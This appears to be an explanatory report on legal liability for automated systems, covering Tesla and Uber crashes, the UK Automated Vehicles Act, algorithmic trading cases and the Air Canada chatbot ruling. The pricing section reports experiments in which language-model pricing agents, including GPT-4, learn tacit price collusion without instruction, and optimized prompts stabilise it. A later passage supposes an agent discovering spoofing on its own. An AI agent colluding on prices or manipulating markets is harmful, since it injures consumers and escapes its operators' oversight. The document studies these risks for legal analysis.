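On July 9 several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and three other business groups argued that product liability law should not require carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry. Courts have long been skeptical of that defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios, although few tugs then carried them. He reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The better question in Tesla's case is whether attention monitoring and road restrictions were practical in a car built in 2019.

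Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company cannot deserve punishment when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But the jury's percentages measure each party's responsibility for the crash, not how blameworthy its conduct was, and a company can knowingly take a serious risk that accounts for only a third of the responsibility. The foundation has a stronger argument that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages, since Tesla did warn drivers and whether it consciously disregarded the danger is open to dispute.

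The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict, or else to limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court used only Tesla's $42.6 million share of compensatory damages, the cap would be about $128 million and Tesla's total bill would fall to about $170 million. If it used the full $129 million, the cap would be $387 million and the $200 million punitive award would stand.

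In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee and that defects led to the crash (*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, Curley, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers added that liability encourages companies to make safer products (*Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, Curley, 2026). In the latest step, reported on November 9, 2026, Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness rather than a defect caused the collision (*Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, Curley, 2026).

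### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can protect the technology in a similar way. When a system fails, people wrongly blame the nearest human, who had limited control over it, and the system's reputation survives. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France jet. *This morning's Observer column*, on the blog Memex, applies the idea to Uber's safety driver.

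The term fits Vasquez badly if it means blaming someone who could not have prevented the harm, because she had a clear view, working brakes and enough time, and she was watching television. It fits much better if it means that one person takes all the blame for a failure that several parties caused. Uber's software misread Herzberg for more than four seconds. Uber had also switched off the backup braking, removed the second operator and seldom checked the recordings, but only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

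California prosecuted another driver in a similar case. In December 2019 Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged Aziz Riad, but not Tesla, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023. This case supports Elish's argument less strongly than Tempe does, because no public investigation on the scale of the NTSB's has established how much Tesla's design contributed. It does show that a criminal court still treats a person using a Level 2 system as the driver, as SAE's definitions do.

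The Benavides verdict only partly fits her argument. The jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on McGee, the nearest human. But it also heard at length about Tesla's choices, and Tesla owes nearly three times the $86.4 million that corresponds to McGee's share.

Some of the difference comes from how criminal and civil cases work. A criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty beyond reasonable doubt, and it cannot find a company 33% guilty. Prosecutors also choose whom to charge, and the driver is the easiest person to prove a case against. A civil jury decides on the balance of the evidence and can divide responsibility, and the victims' lawyers have a strong reason to pursue the company, because it can pay $129 million and the driver cannot.

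A company's liability also depends on whether the driver is its employee. If McGee had been testing the car as a Tesla employee, Tesla would have been vicariously liable for his 67% and would have owed the full $129 million in compensation. Because he was a customer, Tesla owed $86.4 million less. Companies that sell supervised automation to the public therefore have a stronger financial interest in blaming the driver than companies that employ the people who supervise it.

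## Driverless cars and the UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee were legally drivers because the technology they used depended on someone watching the road. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers cars that can drive without anyone doing so. It makes a company, rather than the person in the driving seat, responsible for how an approved car drives itself. The Act follows a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The government is still writing the detailed rules, so no car has yet received this approval.

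### The self-driving test

The government can authorise a car only if it passes the "self-driving test". The car must be designed or adapted to travel autonomously, and be able to do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot would both fail the test because they rely on a person to watch the road and be ready to intervene.

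"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard. The government must publish principles for judging this, and they must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". That is more demanding than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than "an average human driver" over 220 million miles, according to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026). Because the comparison is with an average driver, that figure would help an application but would not be enough to decide it.

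"Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. An infraction is anything that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. The regulator must assume that nobody can prove anything about this hypothetical driver's state of mind, so running a red light counts but an offence that requires proof of intent does not.

Each authorisation covers particular places and conditions, such as motorways in dry weather. It also specifies whether the car needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who could take control but is not controlling it.

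### Who answers for the driving

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the carmaker or the software company, which is responsible for making sure the car continues to meet the standard of the test. If the car commits an infraction, the regulator can order the company to fix the problem, compensate affected road users or pay a penalty. It can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company was careless to impose any of these sanctions.

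A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so it also needs a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. If a robotaxi broke down on a level crossing and the operator's staff ignored the alarm, the operator would be responsible for that failure. The self-driving entity escapes sanctions for an infraction only if the operator's failure "wholly" caused it, so the entity would still be open to sanctions if the software should never have stopped there. Staff in a remote centre may advise the software, but the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) proposes that this advice should not be safety-critical and that the software should keep final responsibility for the driving.

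It will be a crime to use a car on the road with nobody able to control it unless it has both an authorised feature and a licensed operator. If the car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

### A handover, second by second

The hardest cases involve cars that drive themselves for only part of a journey. When such a car needs its user to take over, it issues a "transition demand" with a time limit. Suppose Anna is travelling home on a motorway in a car whose time limit is ten seconds:

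| Time | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00:00 | Anna joins the motorway | Anna, as the driver |
| 18:05:00 | She turns on the self-driving feature and later falls asleep | The self-driving entity |
| 18:40:00 | The car issues a transition demand | The self-driving entity |
| 18:40:10 | The time limit ends and the car alerts her again | Anna, with an exception |
| 18:40:14 | The car stops in the middle lane and a van hits it | Depends on whether the car responded safely |

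From 18:05 Anna is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the car drives, including dangerous driving. She is still immune if the car hits someone at 18:40:06, because the car must keep driving safely and legally until the ten-second time limit ends. At 70 mph it covers about 310 metres in that time.

If Anna wakes at 18:40:06 and grabs the wheel, she becomes the driver. But if the car had already put itself on course for a barrier that no careful and competent driver could have avoided by then, her immunity covers that crash too.

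After her immunity ends at 18:40:10, Part 2 of the Act treats her like a driver who behaved as she did, so prosecutors must still prove an offence, such as careless driving. The car's movements count as her actions only if she caused them.

The car must also deal safely with a person who does not respond. If the crash happens because it fails to do so, Anna keeps her immunity. She only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Whether stopping in the middle lane counts as a failure will depend on rules the government has yet to make. Much of the evidence would come from the car's records, and the company responsible for the car would face sanctions if those records showed a fault.

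A prosecutor might argue that Anna lost her immunity when she fell asleep, because a user-in-charge must be "in position to exercise control". In the Act, that phrase seems to refer to where a person is sitting, but no court has decided the point.

### What the person in the seat must still do

Anna may watch a film on the car's built-in screen, which turns off when the car issues a transition demand. She may not use her phone. She must have a valid licence, be under the alcohol and drug limits, and stay awake and in the driving seat. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) add that she must have insurance, keep the car roadworthy, secure any load and make sure that children wear seat belts. She is also responsible for tolls and for where she parks.

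She loses her immunity if she tampers with the car to make it drive itself where it is not authorised to. She commits a separate offence if she turns the feature on when it would be obvious to a careful user that the car's condition made this dangerous, for example because a tyre was shredded.

### The insurer pays first

A separate law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. The victim has to prove that the car caused the accident, but need not prove carelessness or a defect.

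Suppose the van driver's injuries are worth £200,000 and a court finds the van driver 25% at fault for following too closely. Anna's insurer pays £150,000. It can then recover that money from anyone else liable to the van driver, such as a manufacturer that sold a defective car. If nobody can work out why the car stopped, the insurer bears the cost, which closes the responsibility gap for injuries and property damage.

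The insurer would also compensate Anna for her injuries, with a reduction for her own fault. An ordinary motor policy does not normally compensate drivers for injuries they cause themselves. The 2024 Act amends the 2018 Act so that a car counts as "driving itself" while its authorised feature is engaged. If the feature in Anna's car stays engaged after 18:40:10, she could be prosecuted over the crash and still receive compensation from her insurer for her injuries.

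The insurer cannot refuse to pay an outside victim on the ground that Anna skipped a safety-critical software update. It can recover the money from her if the policy allows it and she knew or should have known that the update was critical. In that case, the policy may also exclude cover for her own injuries.

Deciding who is liable depends on knowing who was in control when the car crashed. The Law Commissions recommended that companies keep records for 39 months of when and where the self-driving feature was on. That covers the three years a victim has to sue, plus three months to retrieve the data. The Department for Transport is considering that rule and a requirement to share the necessary data with insurers.

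### Germany and California

Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres, but is not its driver and does not have to watch it constantly. The vehicle's registered keeper is strictly liable for injuries it causes, and compulsory insurance covers that liability. German authorities can generally fine a person for a traffic offence only if that person acted intentionally or carelessly, so when a driverless car runs a red light, there is no obvious person to fine unless the keeper or the supervisor neglected a duty of their own.

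California had a similar problem, because police wrote traffic tickets to drivers and a driverless car has none. Since July 2026, a state law has let police officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" directly to the manufacturer. A British sanction would also go to the company, but the California notice comes from an officer at the roadside. California has no equivalent of Britain's insurer-first rule, so a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi generally has to prove negligence or a defect, or settle.

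The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also controls permits, which gives it more power over companies than traffic notices do. On November 11, 2026, it banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the company's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had driven into a construction zone on Route 101, and another had tried to pass a rolling police blockade. Waymo then suspended freeway driving across the United States.

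### Pilots in London

Britain is introducing its new framework gradually. Companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in driverless cars since 15 May 2026, but Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no company in London had completed the first stage by early September. A national agency issues the permits, and Transport for London must consent to each service in London. Transport for London had not said when it would publish its guidance on consent, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). The committee also doubted that safety figures from American cities would hold on London's complex roads.

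On 3 September Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in 15 self-driving cars (The Irish Times, *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets*, 2026). They used ordinary minicab licences, so a licensed driver sits at the wheel and remains legally responsible while the software drives. If one of these cars hits a pedestrian, the driver is in much the same position as Vasquez in Tempe. The pedestrian might have to prove negligence in the usual way, because the 2018 Act covers only cars that the government has listed or authorised as able to drive themselves.

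Waymo still hoped in October to launch in London in 2026, according to CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026), but by November Auto Express expected no launch until 2027. The government finished consulting on ten draft safety principles on 9 September, and it cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament approve the final version of the principles. CMS expects the whole Act to be in operation in the second half of 2027, according to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

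### Is the handover fair to the user?

Critics of the transition demand can point out that it puts a person in charge just when the software can no longer cope. Anna may have been watching a film for half an hour, and she has a few seconds to work out where the other cars are. In Tempe, a ten-second handover would have taken too long even if it had begun when the software first detected Elaine Herzberg.

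The Act answers much of this objection. After demanding that the user take control, a car must drive safely until the time limit ends and must still cope if nobody responds, so it cannot simply hand over a sudden emergency. The time limit must also be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and the demand must be perceptible to everyone who may legally be a user-in-charge, including people with disabilities.

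These protections depend on the rules that implement them, and the government has not set a minimum time for the handover. A United Nations regulation on lane-keeping systems requires ten seconds, but a newer UN draft would let manufacturers justify their own figure. According to the government's *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), the draft British safety principles do not cover the handover. In December 2025 the government was still asking for evidence on how well people resume driving after a break and whether they need special training. If the time limit is too short, a user could lose immunity before being able to drive competently.

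### Are sanctions on companies enough?

Anna could have gone to prison if she had driven into the van herself, but when an authorised car causes the same crash, the usual result is an order or a penalty for a company. A company might treat penalties as a running cost. The government has yet to set the maximum penalty, although the Act allows it to base this on turnover. Withdrawing an authorisation would harm the company far more, but a regulator may hesitate to take thousands of cars off the road, especially if their owners have paid for them.

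The Law Commissions recommended civil sanctions for driving errors and new crimes for misleading the regulator. They reasoned that the system depends on companies being candid about safety, and that existing offences such as corporate manslaughter left gaps. Under the Act, a company that gives false safety information, or withholds information it must provide, commits a crime unless it proves it took all reasonable precautions. Prosecutors don't have to find a senior manager who knew the information was false, which would have been difficult for Arizona's prosecutors in the Uber case. The maximum sentence is 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then kills someone. Investigators of serious crashes will look for causes without assigning blame, which should make engineers more willing to talk.

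Civil sanctions also suit software better than they suit people. Convicting Vasquez did not change Uber's code, whereas a compliance notice can require a company to correct the same fault in every car it is responsible for. The California ban changed how Waymo operated across the country within days. Waymo had already recalled 3,900 cars in June over a software fault that could lead them into closed construction zones, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*, but this milder measure was not enough, and in November its cars drove into one again. Britain's regulator will be able to impose a restriction similar to California's by removing motorways from a car's authorisation.

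The new crimes do not cover a company that honestly reports a dangerous design, gets it authorised and whose car then kills someone. Prosecutors could still consider corporate manslaughter, but they would have to prove a gross failure in which senior managers played a substantial part, which could be as hard as it would have been against Uber.

The Act may also expose a new person to blame. A company must name a manager responsible for its safety information, and that manager can be convicted along with the company. The manager can avoid conviction by proving they took every reasonable precaution. A manager who signs off data prepared by hundreds of engineers could end up in the moral crumple zone that Madeleine Clare Elish described, unless the company gives them the time and authority to check the data.

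## Trading and pricing programs and whose intent counts

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act settles in advance which company is responsible for how a car drives. No such law covers most programs that trade or set prices, and many of the rules that apply to them depend on what somebody knew or intended. A program can make a deal in milliseconds while its owner is asleep, so courts have looked at what the people who designed or started it knew or intended.

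### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, the standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. Its program copied prices from other exchanges and posted these offers. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so it stopped posting offers to trade ether and bitcoin. Over the next six days the existing offers dwindled.

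B2C2, another trading firm, used a program designed by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The program calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. Boonen realized that the program would stop working if there were no offers, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April the shortage of offers caused the exchange's software to classify two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price once the cheaper offers had gone. In 13 trades the two customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Nobody at any of the firms approved the trades or knew about them when they happened. Quoine reversed them the next day. B2C2 sued because the exchange's terms said a filled order was "irreversible".

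### The programmer's knowledge

Quoine's main defense was that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal rejected this defense. They held that the customers had made no mistake about the price, because both sides' programs had worked as designed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down, and a false assumption about the circumstances does not make a contract void.

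The majority then asked whether B2C2 would have known of such a mistake. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The majority therefore looked at Boonen's state of mind, asking whether he knew or should have known, when he wrote the program, that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake.

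The relevant period for assessing knowledge ran from the programming until the contract was formed. A programmer has the necessary knowledge if they write the program innocently but later discover that the other side is making a mistake and leave the program running to profit from it.

Boonen did not. The trial judge had accepted that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had lowered it from a higher figure to 50 bitcoin, and then to 10. He thought a trade at 10 was unlikely and had not considered customers trading with borrowed money. Nobody at B2C2 knew about Quoine's failure until after the trades. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract, and damages were left to a later hearing. The trial judge had refused to make it hand over the bitcoin itself, because the price had risen so much that this would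 have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

Like the company in the Law Commission's example that never read its system's messages to investors, B2C2 was legally safer because nobody was watching. If an employee had noticed the malfunction that night and let the program keep trading in the hope of a windfall, B2C2 would probably have lost. The court treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge, but leaving a program to run overnight is ordinary practice.

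### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought, knowing the circumstances in which the trades took place. He thought any such trader would have recognized the error immediately, as Boonen did when he saw the trades. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine's support team about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

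Mance considered the majority's test almost impossible to meet. Boonen would have had to foresee this particular failure, or believe when he wrote the program that nobody would ever pay 10 bitcoin except by mistake. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and did not accept that people who use them agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction. He pointed out that if a mouse had eaten through the cable to Quoine's program, the customers would have needed the same relief even though nobody had been careless.

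The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a chance to review the results. In its view, imagining them meeting on a trading floor and noticing the problem was artificial.

Mance's test gives the fairer result here, since B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. But it makes trades less certain, and traders often act on a completed trade at once. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance would have allowed relief only where it did not harm innocent third parties. That limit would help the later buyers but leave B2C2 unsure what it owned.

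Exchanges can avoid much of this uncertainty through their terms. Quoine tried to do this a month before the trades by posting a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that it had not told users clearly enough for the notice to become part of the contract.

### How a jury found intent in a program's design

Boonen was both B2C2's programmer and one of its directors. In the American case of Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, Coscia hired a contractor to write the program, and the intent that mattered was Coscia's.

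Spoofing, which means placing an order "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", has been a crime in the United States since 2010. In 2011 Coscia had Jeremiah Park write two programs for trading futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a commodity at a later date. In one round of copper trading, the software offered to sell five contracts at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market price. It then placed much larger orders to buy at rising prices just below that. The large orders looked like a surge in demand, and the five contracts sold. The software then placed large orders to sell, bought five contracts back at $3.2750, and cancelled the large orders.

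The round took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the round earned about $62. Coscia's programs repeated this tens of thousands of times over ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

They placed more than 450,000 large orders, and no person decided on any of them individually. Prosecutors still had to prove that Coscia intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. He said that they were real orders that anyone could have accepted. Cancelling was not suspicious in itself either, since he pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. The difference between his small and large orders was much harder to explain:

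| Exchange | Small orders filled | Large orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | About 52% | 0.5% |

Park testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, when one of them was partly filled, or when the small order had been filled. Someone who wanted to buy 50 contracts would have little reason to cancel the order after getting the first ten. Coscia answered "That's just how it was programmed" when regulators asked him why only the large orders had these rules.

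The jury convicted Coscia, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. He was the first trader convicted under the spoofing law, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017). It distinguished his orders from a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level. A stop-loss order may never be carried out, but the trader wants it to be if the price reaches that level.

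Automation made Coscia's intent easier to prove because his cancellation rules existed before any of the orders did. A trader who cancels by hand can claim to have changed their mind.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Boonen chose the fallback price and Coscia chose the cancellation rules. Some pricing programs work out their own strategy instead, and economists have tested whether such programs learn to avoid competing.

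In the standard experiment, two sellers of similar products repeatedly set prices at the same time. The figures below use the market that Emilio Calvano and colleagues designed for a 2020 study, with 1,000 potential customers per round and a cost of $1 per item.

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47, the competitive price | $222 | $222 |
| Both charge $1.93, the price a monopolist would choose | $337 | $337 |
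| A cuts to $1.66 while B stays at $1.93 | $413 | $198 |

If the sellers met only once, A would gain $76 by undercutting B. But if B responds by dropping to the competitive price in the next round and A has to follow, A earns $413 and then $222, a total of $635, compared with $674 if it had left its price alone for both rounds. Each seller can therefore keep its price high to avoid the other's reaction, without the two ever communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

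Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning program, which learns by trial and error how much each price tends to earn in each situation. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, but they settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut too, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which made many economists doubt that it would happen in real markets.

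Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, but not the formula for customer demand. Its instructions were to maximize long-term profit, with no mention of cooperation, retaliation or price wars. The agents couldn't send each other messages and didn't know that their competitor was a computer. They quickly and consistently reached prices above the competitive level.

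Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected profits. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that lower prices could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to what a monopolist would have earned. Agents given the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars in their reasoning. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers returned to a point in the simulation and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and the agent's prices rose substantially. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

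In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two AI agents that valued future profits raised prices 22% above the competitive level and three raised them 36%, but four raised them only 11% and five only 3%. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented sustained coordination. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 agents chose how much to produce instead of what to charge, and average prices were still 12% to 32% above the competitive level.

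How a company sets up its agent also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every sale, which should push prices down almost to cost. Two agents that set a price every round after reading the full history of both sellers' prices kept prices high. Two agents that read only a summary of past results and chose a range of prices every 25 rounds moved toward competitive prices. Most older learning programs also ended up near competitive prices.

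These markets are much simpler than real ones, where costs change and new sellers enter. But the experiments matter because companies have started using generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted it.

### Why competition law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two gas stations on the same corner may both keep prices high because each expects the other to match any cut. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) the Supreme Court held that parallel behavior of this kind is not a conspiracy in itself. One practical reason is that a court could hardly order a gas station to ignore the prices across the street.

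The law easily covers people who agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers. Their agreement was the crime, and the pricing algorithms they had used to carry it out were evidence of it.

Cases are harder when competitors get prices from the same software company. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by hotel guests who complained that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had licensed the same pricing software. The guests had by then dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another, and the court held that separate licenses for the same software did not restrain trade. The hotels could reject the software's recommendations, and the guests did not allege that it passed one hotel's confidential information to another.

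The allegations against RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, were stronger because its software used competing landlords' private data. The Justice Department sued in 2024. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop RealPage from using competitors' private data when recommending rents, and would let it train its models only on private data at least 12 months old.

California and New York have gone further. Since January 2026, California has prohibited using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or pressuring others to adopt the price such an algorithm recommends. The same law makes it easier for claimants to get past the first stage of a case, because they no longer have to include facts in their complaint that tend to rule out independent decisions. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes. It treats landlords as colluding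 if they knowingly or with reckless disregard set rents using software that combines several landlords' data, so tenants do not have to prove that the landlords agreed among themselves.

Neither approach fits the agents that Fish and colleagues tested. Each firm had its own agent, saw only prices that any customer could see and shared nothing. If both firms used the same commercial language model, a claimant in California might argue that the model was a common pricing algorithm, but would still have to prove conspiracy or pressure.

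### When nobody wrote the strategy

The majority in *Quoine* relied on the program being deterministic, and the trial judge expected the law to develop once computers could be said to have a mind of their own. But determinism is a poor test. After training, a Q-learning program can be deterministic, always charging the same price in the same situation, even though no programmer chose that price. The programmer of a simple program that picks between two prices at random, by contrast, knows exactly what it does. The rule works in *Quoine* because Boonen chose the response that caused the trades.

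With language models, even the instructions may not come from a person. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) used an automated process to rewrite pricing agents' instructions to increase profit. The new instructions in effect told agents to keep a steady discount to their rival's price and avoid matching it exactly, and prices became more stable.

The best argument for keeping the rule is that it already covers more than programming. The Singapore majority considered what "the person running the algorithm" knew up to the time of the contract, and asked about a type of mistake rather than its exact details. A manager who sees a report that an agent has kept prices high for six months, and leaves it running, knows what it is doing. The manager also chose the agent's instructions and what data it could see, which Bichler and colleagues found to affect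 prices. Without such a rule, a company could avoid responsibility for a strategy by letting software discover it. Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, made a similar point in 2026, saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

The best argument against the rule is that it assumes knowledge that may not exist. Suppose a company tells a learning agent to make money trading copper, and the agent discovers that placing large orders and later canceling them will move the price. Its trading record could look just like Coscia's, but no one like Park could testify about decoys, and no person would have written the cancellation rules. A jury could see what the agent did but would have little basis for finding that anyone intended it. In 2013 the federal commodities regulator said that spoofing requires more than recklessness, even in civil cases.

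A court could say that the company should have known what its agent might do, but that is close to negligence, which is a weak basis for sending someone to prison. It is also unclear what the person who wrote the instructions should have foreseen, since in Fish's experiments a few ordinary words changed the prices. The agent's written reasoning might help, as it can describe a plan more openly than a human conspirator would. But in the Law Commission's view, information held by a system is not a person's knowledge, so the reasoning would not prove what the company knew at the time.

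The rule seems sound for choices that people made and for behavior they later learned about. It can't deal with the first harm from a strategy nobody knew about, so regulators must rely on duties that don't require intent in those cases. For example, American commodities firms that must register with the regulator have a duty to supervise their trading diligently. Mance's test would still work in a contract case, because it depends on how a reasonable trader would see the result, not on who designed it.

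High prices raise a further problem, because a shop owner can know that her agent avoids price wars without having agreed to anything with her competitors. She could also lawfully avoid price wars herself. Tacit collusion among people is legal too, so this gap in the law is not new, but agents may make tacit collusion faster and more common, particularly in markets with two or three sellers.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* notes that nobody can check how executives reason either, and favors judging conduct. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found tacit collusion even with a small open model, and argues for certifying agents before they make market decisions. Certification would have to cover how a company deploys an agent as well as the model itself, because the same model can compete in one setup and keep prices high in another.

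Courts would also have to find a remedy. Replacing the agent did not restore competition in a small pilot reported in *Sticky Collusion* (2026). Pairs of agents settled on prices near the monopoly level in three of five markets. Replacing one or both agents in those markets usually broke the pattern, but only because the new agents started with prices even higher than a monopolist would charge.

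## AI that serves a user at Air Canada, Google and Perplexity

The customers who paid 250 times the market price on Quoine's exchange never saw the offers their accounts accepted. People who use a chatbot, an AI search summary or a shopping assistant see what the system produces, and three companies have argued that this shifts responsibility toward those users. Air Canada argued that a customer should have checked its chatbot's answer against another page. Google made a similar argument about readers of its AI summaries. Perplexity, an AI company, argued that when its assistant shopped on Amazon, its users were the ones acting. Air Canada and Google lost, while Perplexity has so far won.

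### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip.

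Moffatt bought full-price tickets both ways and applied for a partial refund on November 17, but never got one. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt then brought a small claim in British Columbia without a lawyer. Christopher Rivers, the Civil Resolution Tribunal member who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), treated the case as a claim for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made an inaccurate statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

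Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

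If an employee had made the mistake, Air Canada would normally have been vicariously liable. Rivers did not need that doctrine because the chatbot's words counted as Air Canada's own. English law does not extend vicarious liability to AI.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way of knowing which part was accurate, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

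Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The fares and taxes listed in the decision imply damages of C$670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20. Rivers did not reduce the damages for Moffatt's failure to check the other page.

The decision is weak authority for other cases because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. Rivers could therefore find it careless without examining how it had tested the chatbot. A company that tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected the errors it found might not be liable in negligence for a rare remaining mistake.

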